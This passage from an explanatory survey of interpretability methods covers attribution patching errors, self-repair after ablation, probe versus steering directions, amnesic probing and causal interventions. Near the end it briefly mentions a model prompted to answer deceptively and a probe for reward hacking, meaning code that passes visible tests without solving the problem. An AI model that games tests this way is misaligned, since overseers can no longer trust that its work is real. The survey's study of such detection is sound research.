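Adding the ½ δᵀHδ term improves the estimate but takes about twice as many backward passes. The multi-step version in the table splits the patch into five smaller steps and corrects each one. In the "names" task, a model continues a sentence such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to". The "facts" task tests factual recall.

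| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The one-step correction increased the error on Pythia-410M because the patches were too large for a second-order estimate. On factual recall, attribution patching was off by at least 41 per cent in all five models tested, and no correction removed much of the error. The two-number network shows one way this can happen. The function is flat at a = 2, so its second derivative is also zero, and no correction computed at that point can recover the missing effect.

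Errors of this size can change which components a researcher studies. Each attention layer in GPT-2 has several heads that work in parallel. On the names task, one head ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by more than a factor of four. The correction moved it up to 12th.

Patching a few components can also improve the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many components' errors on a prompt share the same sign. They patched a small sample of components and added the median error to the other estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates. Corrections learned on earlier prompts were less dependable. They cut the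 error in average effects by 75 to 79 per cent on factual recall, but raised it by 52 per cent for one model on the names task.

Attribution patching is best used to shortlist components, as Kramár and colleagues recommend. Actually patching the shortlisted components reveals any that scored too high. This check misses important components that scored too low to make the list, so Kramár and colleagues also patch random groups of the remaining components to limit how large a missed effect could be.

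### Later layers that compensate for an ablation

Real patching and ablation measure the total effect of a change, including how later layers respond, and that response sometimes hides most of the direct effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated single attention layers in a language model with 7 billion parameters by replacing their outputs, using factual prompts such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They compared the change in the top token's logit with the layer's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to that logit with everything else held fixed. For most layers and prompts, ablation lowered the logit by less than the direct effect, although one would expect it to fall by at least that much.

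Ablating layer 18, for example, made the attention part of layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading token's logit, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

McGrath and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy network. One part passes on the input u. A backup outputs 0 while that part works and u if it fails, so the network outputs u either way. Ablating the first part has no effect, although it supplied the whole output before. If the backup is instead an eraser that always outputs the negative of the first part, the measured effect is also zero, because the network outputs 0 with or without the ablation.

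Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for compensation after ablating single attention heads on ordinary training text. They define it as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later heads across several families of models, but it varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Possibly 30 per cent of the repair came from the final normalisation step, which rescales the activation before the model computes logits. Removing a head usually makes the activation shorter, so the rescaling amplifies what is left. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

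Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose one. They asked four models whether short statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the signal in these core neurons by a dose λ. At λ = 1 a neuron keeps its normal value, at λ = −1 it takes its value on the matching statement of the opposite kind, and at λ = 0 it sits halfway between. Within that range, the contribution E of a later component to the correct answer was close to a straight line:

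E(λ) = own + γλ

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ that reliably differed from zero, and the slope was negative in 52 of these. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 components counterweights. The counterweights oppose the core signal while the model runs normally, and their opposition shrinks in proportion to the signal. An ablation that removes the signal therefore also reduces the opposition, which looks like repair even though nothing switches on in response to the damage.

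The straight lines support this account for true-or-false questions, but Ahmad and colleagues tested only that task in these models and chose components whose output favours or suppresses words about truth. They attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the response to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The different ablation methods may explain part of the gap. Deleting a whole head shortens the activation, whereas replacing a neuron's value with its value on a similar statement does not necessarily do so.

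Their dose scale also shows how arbitrary a standard ablation can be. Suppose a core neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. The halfway point is 4, and each unit of change in the neuron's value changes the dose by one. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement is a dose of −4, far beyond its value on the false one. Setting it to zero on the false statement is a dose of +4, which exaggerates the neuron's signal instead of removing it. Replacing the neuron's value with its average over many prompts, or with its value on a random prompt, gives other doses. An ablation score therefore depends on the replacement value as well as on the component.

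### Why these scores do not identify content

Even if we corrected every error described so far and knew the exact effect of every possible change to an activation on a given prompt, we would still not know what any direction encodes. Those effects depend on the activation's current value and on the part of the network after it. What the activation encodes depends on the part before it, which determines which inputs produce which values.

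If a direction separates singular from plural subjects, we could replace the early layers with new ones that produce exactly the same activations on the two prompts used for patching but make the direction track verb tense on all other prompts. Every gradient, attribution score and patching effect for those two prompts would stay the same, although the direction would now encode tense.

Researchers can link a patching result to a concept through their choice of prompts. If two prompts differ only in a name, and patching a component between them changes the answer, the component probably carries something that depends on the name. This inference depends on the prompts being well matched and on many such pairs giving the same result, and even a carefully matched patch can mislead.

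Knowing which output a direction affects does not establish what the direction encodes either. Ahmad and colleagues labelled each component by the words its output makes more or less likely. One neuron in Llama-3-8B suppresses "lie", "lies" and "lying", but in the unmodified model it worked slightly against the correct answer on both true and false statements, so its label is not evidence that it helps the model recognise true statements. McGrath and colleagues warn that the layers that suppress the leading token may have no clear meaning in terms of the input text, because they respond to the model's own computation. Averaging Jacobians over many contexts gives activations more stable labels, but these labels still describe outputs.

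Different directions can also have the same effect. In the three-number network described earlier, raising B by one or C by two adds 2 to the output, although only C encodes the concept. Similarly, two steering vectors that point in different directions can change a model's behaviour equally.

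## When the best direction for reading is not the best for changing

When a probe detects a concept well, researchers often add the probe's weight vector to activations, hoping to get more of the concept in the output. This can fail even if the network uses the concept, because the weights that best detect a concept usually point in a different direction from the change the concept makes to an activation.

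### Scores and displacements

Probe weights and gradients score activations, while steering vectors and SAE decoder vectors shift them. All of these are lists of d numbers, so it is arithmetically possible to shift an activation with a scoring vector.

Displacements and probe weights respond differently to a change of units. Suppose a researcher records the first entry of every activation in units a tenth as large, so its values become ten times bigger. The displacement (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), but the probe weights (1, 1) must become (0.1, 1) to give the same scores as before. The two vectors were identical and now point in very different directions, although neither the network nor the data has changed. In general, if every activation h becomes Ah for some invertible matrix A, a displacement v becomes Av and a weight vector w becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw. The two rules agree when A is a rotation, but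 not when it stretches some entries more than others.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists encountered this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two kinds of vector. A filter extracts a signal from the measurements, and a pattern lists how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. In the paper's simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal, so the best filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because only the first sensor picks up the signal. A surgeon who used large filter weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

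The best linear filter has a simple formula when the activations in two classes are Gaussian with the same covariance:

w = Σ_W⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the class means, and Σ_W is the within-class covariance matrix, which measures how much the entries vary, separately and together, among examples of the same class. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ_W reduces the weight on directions that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the concept. It can also put weight on an entry that is useful only for canceling noise in another.

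An activation with two entries shows how far apart w and Δμ can be. Let z be a concept that equals +1 or −1 equally often, and let n be an unrelated quantity, such as how formal the text is, that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The activation is h = (z + n, n), plus independent Gaussian noise with variance 0.1 in each entry. Then

Σ_W = [[1.1, 1], [1, 1.1]] and Δμ = (2, 0)

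The inverse of Σ_W is [[1.1, −1], [−1, 1.1]] / 0.21, so the best probe is proportional to (1.1, −1), about 42 degrees away from the mean difference. Nearly half of the probe's weight is on the second entry, which carries no information about z on its own but cancels almost all of n. The resulting score is 1.1z + 0.1n plus a little noise, and it classifies about 99 per cent of activations correctly. Scoring along the mean difference uses only the first entry, which still contains n, and classifies about 83 per cent correctly.

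Steering with the mean difference moves the activation by (2, 0), exactly the change that occurs when z goes from −1 to +1 and n stays the same. The activation encodes z as the gap between its two entries, so raising z by 2 along the probe direction takes a move of about (1.05, −0.95). The later layers then receive an activation in which n has also fallen by 0.95, almost a full standard deviation. A researcher who wanted to change only the concept would also have made the text less formal.

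The probe direction can still have the larger effect on an output. If an output depends only on z, computed as the first entry minus the second, a move of length one along the probe direction raises the output by 1.41, compared with 1 for the same move along the mean difference. But the move along the probe direction also disturbs everything that depends on n. If the output depends on the first entry alone, moves of length one along the probe direction and the mean difference raise it by 0.74 and 1, respectively. A fair comparison of steering directions therefore has to measure their effects on the concept while holding their side effects equal.

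Haufe and colleagues proved that one can recover the pattern from a filter by multiplying it by the covariance of all the data:

pattern ∝ Σ_h w

This is the covariance of each entry with the probe's score. In the example, Σ_h = [[2.1, 1], [1, 1.1]] and the product is (1.31, 0), which points along the mean difference again.

Penalizing large weights does not replace the conversion. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 sensors, trained classifiers on them and compared the weights with the true pattern. The correlation was 0.44 without a penalty, and 0.65 and 0.76 with two common penalties. After conversion, it was at least 0.96 in every case. The weights also varied much more between datasets than the converted patterns did, because the weights depend on the noise.

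A pattern can include incidental differences between the examples used to compute it. If test prompts mostly look like exam questions, as in Devbunova's usual training data, the mean difference contains the exam format along with anything specific to testing, and adding it changes both. A pattern also describes how activations vary, whether or not that variation affects the output. In the three-number network described earlier, the mean difference was (2, 0, 2), so half of the change was to A, which has no effect on the output.

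### An inner product that matches reading to writing

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) studied the same problem at the network's output in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. The logit of a word y is λ · γ(y), where λ is the final activation and γ(y) is the word's vector in the output matrix. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are therefore λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)), so that difference is a reading direction for gender. If other pairs, such as "man" and "woman", give the same direction, we can use one vector γ̄ to read gender for all of them.

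A writing direction λ̄ for gender should make female words likelier than male ones and leave unrelated choices alone, such as the choice between English and French. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary freely, as gender and language do across "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". For a concept W and every concept Z that is separable from it, they require

λ̄_W · γ̄_W > 0 and λ̄_W · γ̄_Z = 0

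Adding the reading direction γ̄_W would meet the second condition only if γ̄_W were at right angles to every γ̄_Z, and in general it need not be. They solve this by using a different inner product. A causal inner product is a rule ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv, where the matrix M is chosen so that the reading directions of any two separable concepts have inner product zero. If there are enough separable concepts to span the space, Mγ̄_W is then the writing direction for W. To estimate M, they assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary, and set M to the inverse covariance of the word vectors.

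The two-entry example shows what M does. Without the small noise, (1, −1) reads z exactly and (0, 1) reads n. Suppose each word's vector is a mixture of these two directions, in uncorrelated amounts with variance 1. The word vectors then have covariance [[1, −1], [−1, 2]], whose inverse is M = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]. Multiplying by M turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), which raises z by 1 and leaves n unchanged. It turns (0, 1) into (1, 1), which raises n and leaves z unchanged.

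Here, M equals the covariance of the noise-free activations, so this method and the one from neuroimaging give the same result. The results may differ in a real model, because this method uses the covariance of word vectors, while the neuroimaging method uses the covariance of activations.

Park and colleagues tested their conversion on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. They defined 27 concepts by word pairs, and for 26 of them the pairs clearly shared a direction. Adding the converted male-to-female direction raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" without changing those of "King" over "king". For the prompt "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five.

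The theory covers only the final activation and the word vectors, while most probing and steering happens in the middle layers. Even at the last layer, separability doesn't determine M uniquely, and Park and colleagues chose the simplest version that fits their assumptions. The post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the right angles Park and colleagues observed occur almost everywhere, including where they should not. If so, right angles between separable concepts are poor evidence that M captures meaning, and a steering direction can fairly easily pass the test of leaving one unrelated concept undisturbed.

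A later practical test of M was also negative. In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) used the covariance of the word vectors to help transfer concept directions between languages, across 17 models and four language pairs. The method beat a plain rotation 50.3 per cent of the time. When they replaced the covariance's characteristic directions with random ones but kept its spread of variances, the method beat the rotation 51.0 per cent of the time, so the specific directions did not help with this task.

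The other main finding fits the theory better. Differences between word vectors lay mostly in directions where the vocabulary varies a lot, while differences between mean activations lay mostly in directions where it varies little. Multiplying a reading direction by the inverse covariance also shifts it toward directions of low variance. The support is loose, since random directions show part of the same shift, and the activation directions showed more of it than matched random ones in only 13 of the 17 models.

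### When an average gradient equals a regression slope

Gradients are scoring vectors too, and under one condition the average gradient of an output is also its best linear predictor. This result is called Stein's identity, after the statistician Charles Stein. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses it to explain the Jacobian lens (J-lens), a method that uses averaged Jacobians to name activations by the words they make more likely.

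Suppose a researcher only observes activations h and outputs f(h), and fits the best linear prediction of the output. Least squares gives the slope

W* = Cov(f(h), h) Σ⁻¹

where Σ is the covariance of h. Like the best probe, this is a filter, built from an inverse covariance. The average Jacobian E[J(h)] comes from derivatives instead. To compare them, let p(h) be the probability density of the activations. For one output and one entry h_j, integration by parts gives

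E[∂f/∂h_j] = ∫ (∂f/∂h_j) p dh = −∫ f (∂p/∂h_j) dh

provided that f times p goes to zero far from the origin. Since ∂p/∂h_j equals p times ∂log p/∂h_j, this becomes

E[∂f/∂h_j] = −E[f(h) ∂log p/∂h_j]

For a Gaussian with mean μ, the gradient of log p is −Σ⁻¹(h − μ). Substituting it for every output and entry gives

E[J(h)] = E[f(h)(h − μ)ᵀ] Σ⁻¹ = Cov(f(h), h) Σ⁻¹ = W*

For example, suppose h is a single number with mean 0, variance 1 and E[h⁴] = 3, and the output is f(h) = h³. The average derivative is then 3E[h²] = 3, and the least-squares slope is E[h⁴]/E[h²] = 3.

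The match breaks down when activations are not Gaussian, and a concept with two values is a case in point. Let h = z + e, where z is again +1 or −1 and e is Gaussian noise with variance 0.1. The activations now form two clusters. For the same output h³, the average derivative is 3.3 but the least-squares slope is only 1.48, because the fitted line mainly joins the two clusters while the curve is steep inside each of them. Yan and colleagues give the exact gap as

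W* − E[J(h)] = E[(f(h) − E[f(h)]) r(h)ᵀ]

where r(h) is the difference between the true gradient of log p and the Gaussian one.

The derivation also assumes that the output depends only on h. In a transformer, the output usually also depends on activations at other token positions, and if these are correlated with h, the least-squares coefficients for h include their influence. The same problem occurs in the three-number network, where predicting y from A alone gives a slope of 1 even though the gradient of y with respect to A is 0. The slope and gradient would still differ if z were Gaussian.

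Even where the two slopes agree, a straight line cannot reproduce a curved function. Yan and colleagues count this error separately from the slope error, and report that both shrink in Qwen3-8B's layers closer to the output. That fits the J-lens's poor results in early layers. Their formula for the total error adds the squared slope error without weighting it by the covariance of the activations, so the trend across layers is more informative than the size of the error.

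When the identity holds, the average gradient is a filter for the output and can include weights that only cancel noise, so it may not be a good steering vector. For example, an output that computes z from the two-entry activation has the gradient (1, −1), and adding that vector disturbs n much as adding the probe does.

### Probing and steering along one family of directions

How much this matters in language models is an empirical question, and in November 2026 an experiment addressed it directly. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, compared a whole range of directions between the best probe and the mean difference:

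w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

I is the identity matrix. At λ = 0 this is the best linear probe, and as λ grows the covariance matters less and the direction turns towards Δμ. In the two-entry example, the family looks like this:

| λ | Direction | Angle from Δμ | Accuracy | Change in n when z rises by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.1, −1) | 42° | 99% | −0.95 |
| 1.1 | (2.2, −1) | 24° | 94% | −0.63 |
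| 11 | (12.1, −1) | 5° | 85% | −0.15 |
| No limit | (1, 0) | 0° | 83% | 0 |

Sadeghi and Becker tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B at a layer a little before the middle of each. For truthfulness, they used TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and measured how much steering widened the gap between the log-likelihoods of the true answer and the best false one. For sentiment, they used Yelp reviews and measured the log-odds of positive over negative words in the model's continuation. They scored probing by AUROC on held-out texts.

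Steering a model more strongly has larger effects on both the task and unrelated text, so the researchers compared directions at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. They steered each model on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the next-token probabilities moved. They then measured each direction's effect on truthfulness or sentiment at the strength that produced a fixed, small divergence. This controls the disturbance on unrelated text but not on the task itself.

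The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference reached only 0.60 to 0.89. Directions closer to the mean difference worked better for steering in all six combinations of model and concept. In the table, τ is the average within-class variance per entry (1.1 in the two-entry example). The direction at λ = τ is at or near the best probe, and the last two columns give its steering effect as a percentage of the mean difference's effect.

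| Concept and model | Best λ for probing | Best λ for steering | Effect at τ | Effect at τ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 100% | 54% |

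Probing works best near τ rather than at 0 because there are fewer examples than entries in an activation, so the estimated covariance is unreliable without some smoothing.

The last column comes from a control in which the sentiment probe and steering used the same text. In the main runs, the probe used the first 120 words of a review, but steering acted on a prompt with only the first 24 words and a closing phrase. With matched texts, the direction at τ steered sentiment much more weakly. In the main runs, an intermediate direction also steered sentiment 27 to 56 per cent more strongly than the mean difference, but with matched texts this advantage remained only in Qwen.

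Gemma's ratio of 130 per cent for truthfulness shows the opposite pattern, mostly because the mean difference had a weaker effect in that run. Matching the texts required dropping an instruction from the prompt, which cut the mean difference's effect to about a third of what it had been. The best steering directions in that run still lay further towards the mean difference than the best probes did.

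That ordering is the most stable finding. It held in 59 of 60 combinations when Sadeghi and Becker repeated the test at ten depths. It also held in all four cases they could compare when they rotated the activation instead of adding to it. The claim that the mean difference itself steers best has weaker support, because the best point often fell short of the mean difference and varied with the layer, the texts and the steering method.

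Assuming that only the part of a push along Δμ changes the behaviour explains most of the probe's weakness on truthfulness in Llama and Qwen. A direction's effect then depends on its cosine with Δμ and on how hard one can push before reaching the side-effect limit. Near the best probe, the cosine was only 0.25 to 0.46 across the models, and the limit allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as along Δμ. In Gemma, this calculation underestimated the effect throughout.

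The experiment used directions computed from the formula, but a probe trained by logistic regression on few examples can find a different direction. A test on images suggests that trained probes can do even worse. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to change the colour that a model reports for an object in a photograph by subtracting the vector for the true colour and adding the vector for another. With raw probe weights as the vectors, this worked 3.7 per cent of the time in a Qwen and a Gemma model. Vectors based on the centre of each colour's activations worked at least 84.7 per cent of the time in all three models tested.

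Reading and writing directions may also differ in how well they transfer between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between two models' activations on neutral text. They used the map from the first model to the second to transfer displacements, and the transpose of the reverse map to transfer probe weights, because the two kinds of vector transform differently. A transferred probe kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance AUROC of the second model's own probe, while a transferred mean difference kept 44 to 93 per cent of the steering effect. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the mean difference kept a smaller share than the matching probe. This gap is suggestive at best, because AUROCs near 1 leave little room for differences and the maps fitted the concept texts less well than neutral ones. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by criteria fixed in advance.

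Covariance explains why a probe's weights include noise cancellation, but a steering direction also has to move something that the later layers respond to. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured this in four language models with 50 concepts. They define the expression of a concept as the total probability of the next tokens associated with it, and write the effect of a small push v as

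change in expression ≈ σ_p(Jv) × σ_p(r) × Corr_p(r, Jv)

J is the Jacobian of the logits at the current activation, and r is a list with 1 for each token that expresses the concept and 0 for the rest. The standard deviations σ_p and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The first factor, capacity, measures how much the push changes the logits relative to one another. The second, responsiveness, depends on the current total probability P of the concept's tokens. It equals √(P(1 − P)), which is 0.5 when P is one half but only about 0.1 when P is 1 per cent. The third, alignment, is positive if the push favours the concept's tokens and negative if it suppresses them.

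Mean differences had 26.4 per cent more capacity than linear probes of the same length. The output was sensitive mostly to changes along a few dozen directions, about 1 per cent of the residual stream's dimensions, and these directions changed with the context. The same vector could therefore promote a concept in one prompt and suppress it in another.

Shafran and Geva then trained "causal probes", which could use only high-capacity directions. These probes steered 17 to 118 per cent better than ordinary ones, depending on the model, and detected the concept only 3 per cent less well. A network may therefore use a concept even if an ordinary probe for it steers poorly, because another direction may detect the concept almost as well and have far more influence.

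## Information a probe can read but the model does not use

If changing a direction that encodes a concept does not affect a network's output, that is weak evidence that the network ignores the concept. A stronger test is to remove everything that probes can find about the concept and check whether the network gets worse at its task. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied this test to BERT, an older language model that predicts words from the text on both sides of them.

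### Amnesic probing

For each property, such as part of speech, Elazar and colleagues trained a linear probe and deleted its direction from every activation:

h′ = h − (h · w)w

Here w is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length one. The activation now has no component along w, but a new probe may still find the property along another direction. They therefore trained another probe, deleted its direction too, and repeated this until a new probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They then had BERT predict words from what was left of the activation.

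Deleting hundreds of directions could harm any network, so one control deleted the same number of random directions. A second control supplied the correct labels as extra input and retrained the output layer, to test whether losing the property could explain the damage. Accuracy then recovered to at least 92 per cent for every property except dependency labels (which mark each word's grammatical role), where it reached only 74 per cent.

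The table gives results for the last layer. BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any deletion was 94 per cent.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
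| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes read phrase boundaries well (guessing would score about 59 per cent), but deleting that information did not harm the model. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage caused by deletion, although six is a very small sample for a correlation.

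### Removing all of a property and nothing else

Deleting a property to test whether a network uses it can give a misleading result. The network's output may stay the same because some of the property survived the deletion, even though the network uses it. The output may also change only because the deletion destroyed other information.

*Refit the Probe* illustrates incomplete removal with an activation that holds the same value twice, h = (y, y). If a probe reads the first copy, deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The output then stays the same if the later layers read the second copy, even though the network uses y. If they read the first copy, the output collapses even though the activation still contains y.

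In the paper's experiments, small networks learned tasks such as parity, which means tracking whether a string has contained an odd or even number of ones. After one deletion, a new probe was almost as accurate as the original in 58 of 60 trained networks. On parity and a similar task, deleting one direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9 per cent. Repeated deletion, of up to 100 of the 128 directions, reduced above-chance accuracy by 78 to 98 per cent in nine of ten combinations of task and network type. Deleting as many random directions reduced it by at most 3.9 per cent. The small loss after one deletion might therefore have wrongly suggested that the networks ignored the information.

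Deletion can also remove too much: BERT's activations have 768 entries, so deleting 738 directions leaves little information of any kind. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties. For two of them, random deletion did more harm than targeted deletion, so INLP gave no evidence that BERT used either property.

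They also tried two gentler methods. Mean projection deletes one direction per class, the difference between that class's mean activation and the mean of the rest. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) provably removes everything that a linear probe could use. For dependency labels, each method needed to delete only 41 directions to bring probe accuracy close to chance. Word accuracy fell to 79 per cent with mean projection and 87 per cent with LEACE, compared with 9 per cent in their INLP run. Deleting 41 random directions left it near 94 per cent. BERT does seem to use dependency labels, but most of the damage under INLP came from removing other information.

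Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both kinds of error with separately trained probes. In "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", they tried to change the grammatical number BERT encodes for "boy" without changing the number it encodes for "keys". Completeness measures how close the separate probe's prediction for "boy" comes to the intended one, and selectivity measures how little its prediction for "keys" changes. INLP, which deletes the number, scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity at its best setting. A method that uses the same kind of classifiers but pushes the activation to the opposite number scored 1.00 and 0.72.

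Canby and colleagues suggest a reason for the gap. Every subject in an English sentence has a grammatical number, so a probe trained on real sentences may misjudge an activation after its number information is deleted. If so, the low completeness score is partly due to measurement error. Switching the number between singular and plural is also a more direct way than deletion to test whether the model uses it.

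### Counting objects in images

Patching replaces an activation with one from a real input instead of an artificial blank. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used it on a 12-layer vision transformer they had trained to count up to ten black shapes, which it did perfectly. A vision transformer cuts an image into tiles and treats each tile as a token. An extra token, called CLS, gathers information from the tiles, and the network computes its answer from CLS.

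Researchers paired an image of two objects, A and B, with a copy that had B removed. Object A is identical in both images, so its token should differ only in the information it carries about the rest of the image. In the middle layers, moving A's activation from the two-object image into the one-object image changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse swap changed it from 2 to 1. Yet linear probes recovered the count from object tokens only weakly at that depth. In the final layers, probes read the count from object tokens with over 90 per cent accuracy, but swapping those tokens' activations no longer changed the answer.

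The final-layer result follows partly from the model's design. After the last attention step, no information can move from an object token to CLS, so whatever the token encodes at that point cannot affect the answer. This makes the result an unusually clear case of unused information. The evidence is weaker in the layers just before, because Huang and Chang patched only a few tokens at a time and the others still carried the original count.

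The middle-layer result depends on how reliable the probes are. They were trained on about 750 images, using activations with 768 entries, to classify the exact count among ten options. A token might encode something less specific, such as whether other objects are present. Further patches support this. Moving the rectangle's token from a four-object image into an image of the rectangle alone raised the answer to 2, never to 4. So the token did influence the answer, but it probably didn't encode the exact count that the probes were trained to detect.

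Probes read the count from the CLS token with over 90 per cent accuracy by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention keeps adding information from the object tokens, which would override a patched value. They found the same general patterns in 20 image pairs, all tested on one trained network.

### A truth probe taken apart

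A probe's direction can combine information that affects the model's output with information that does not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to separate the two for a truth probe. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively, and it replied "True" or "False". The probe at layer 20 distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

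An SAE with 16,384 features broke the activations into parts, which the researchers ranked in two ways:

probe alignment = |w · d_i|

gradient sensitivity = average of |∂M/∂f_i|

Here w is the probe's weight vector, d_i is feature i's decoder vector and f_i is the feature's value. M is the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False", so its sign determines the answer. The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features and 22 of their top 200, though this is more than the 0.6 and 2.4 expected by chance.

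Tiwari and colleagues then ablated features by subtracting f_i d_i from the activation, and counted how many answers flipped. Ablating 16 features near the top of both rankings flipped 13 per cent of answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27 per cent. Ablating probe-only features, which ranked high for alignment but not for sensitivity, flipped 6 per cent, and ablating random features flipped 1 per cent. The random control is weak because most SAE features are inactive on any given input.

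Repeating the comparison with five random seeds and data samples gave a narrower gap, with rates of 10.5 per cent for 23 shared features and 5.9 per cent for 23 probe-only features. Ranking features on half of the data and ablating them on the other half gave rates of 12.2 per cent for shared features and 8.5 per cent for probe-only features.

The selection also favours the shared set. A flip is a change in the sign of M, and shared features are chosen partly because M is sensitive to them, while the probe-only set excludes such features. Tiwari and colleagues also tested a set chosen by gradient alone, which is needed to see how much of the shared set's advantage this explains. The table gives averages over five seeds.

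| What they ablated | Answers flipped | Change in probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 features from an activity-weighted mask | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| 16 shared features | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The gradient-only set did no better than the probe-aligned one, so selecting by gradient alone does not produce the shared set's advantage. The gradient-only set probably included inactive features, as such rankings tend to. Neither ranking measures activity, although Tiwari and colleagues argue that the shared set works because it keeps features that are both active and aligned. Both rankings also ignore signs, so a set can contain features that push the answer in opposite directions. As the researchers ablated more shared features, the flip rate rose to 31 per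 cent at 96 features, then fell to 10 per cent at 126 because the later features cancelled the effect of the earlier ones.

The mask in the first row came from a different procedure, which looked for a few features whose values, multiplied by their alignment, reproduced the probe's score. The procedure used no gradients, but its mask flipped the most answers. Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1 per cent, so the probe had found a direction that influences the answer. A feature's alignment alone is not enough to judge its importance.

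Ablating the 16 shared features probably changed answers mostly through directions other than the probe's. It changed the probe's score by only 4.9 per cent (last column), so it barely moved the activation along the probe direction. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these features hold much of the direction's effect, because ablating them flipped two-thirds as many answers as removing the whole direction, but the small change in the probe's score makes that doubtful.

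It is also unclear whether the model was using truth as such. In a run with 800 statements, ablating the shared features changed 86 of Gemma's answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". Gemma had answered "True" far more often to begin with, but its "True" answers also flipped at a higher rate, 12 per cent compared with 4 per cent of its "False" answers. This looks more like the loss of a general tendency to answer "True" than the loss of information about which statements are true.

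The results cover only one model, one layer, one SAE and one task. When the researchers tried the method on a probe for reward hacking (code that passes visible tests without solving the problem), the SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26 per cent of the probe's score. The SAE had left out most of the signal, so ablating SAE features could not test that signal.

### Concept hierarchies and spatial reasoning

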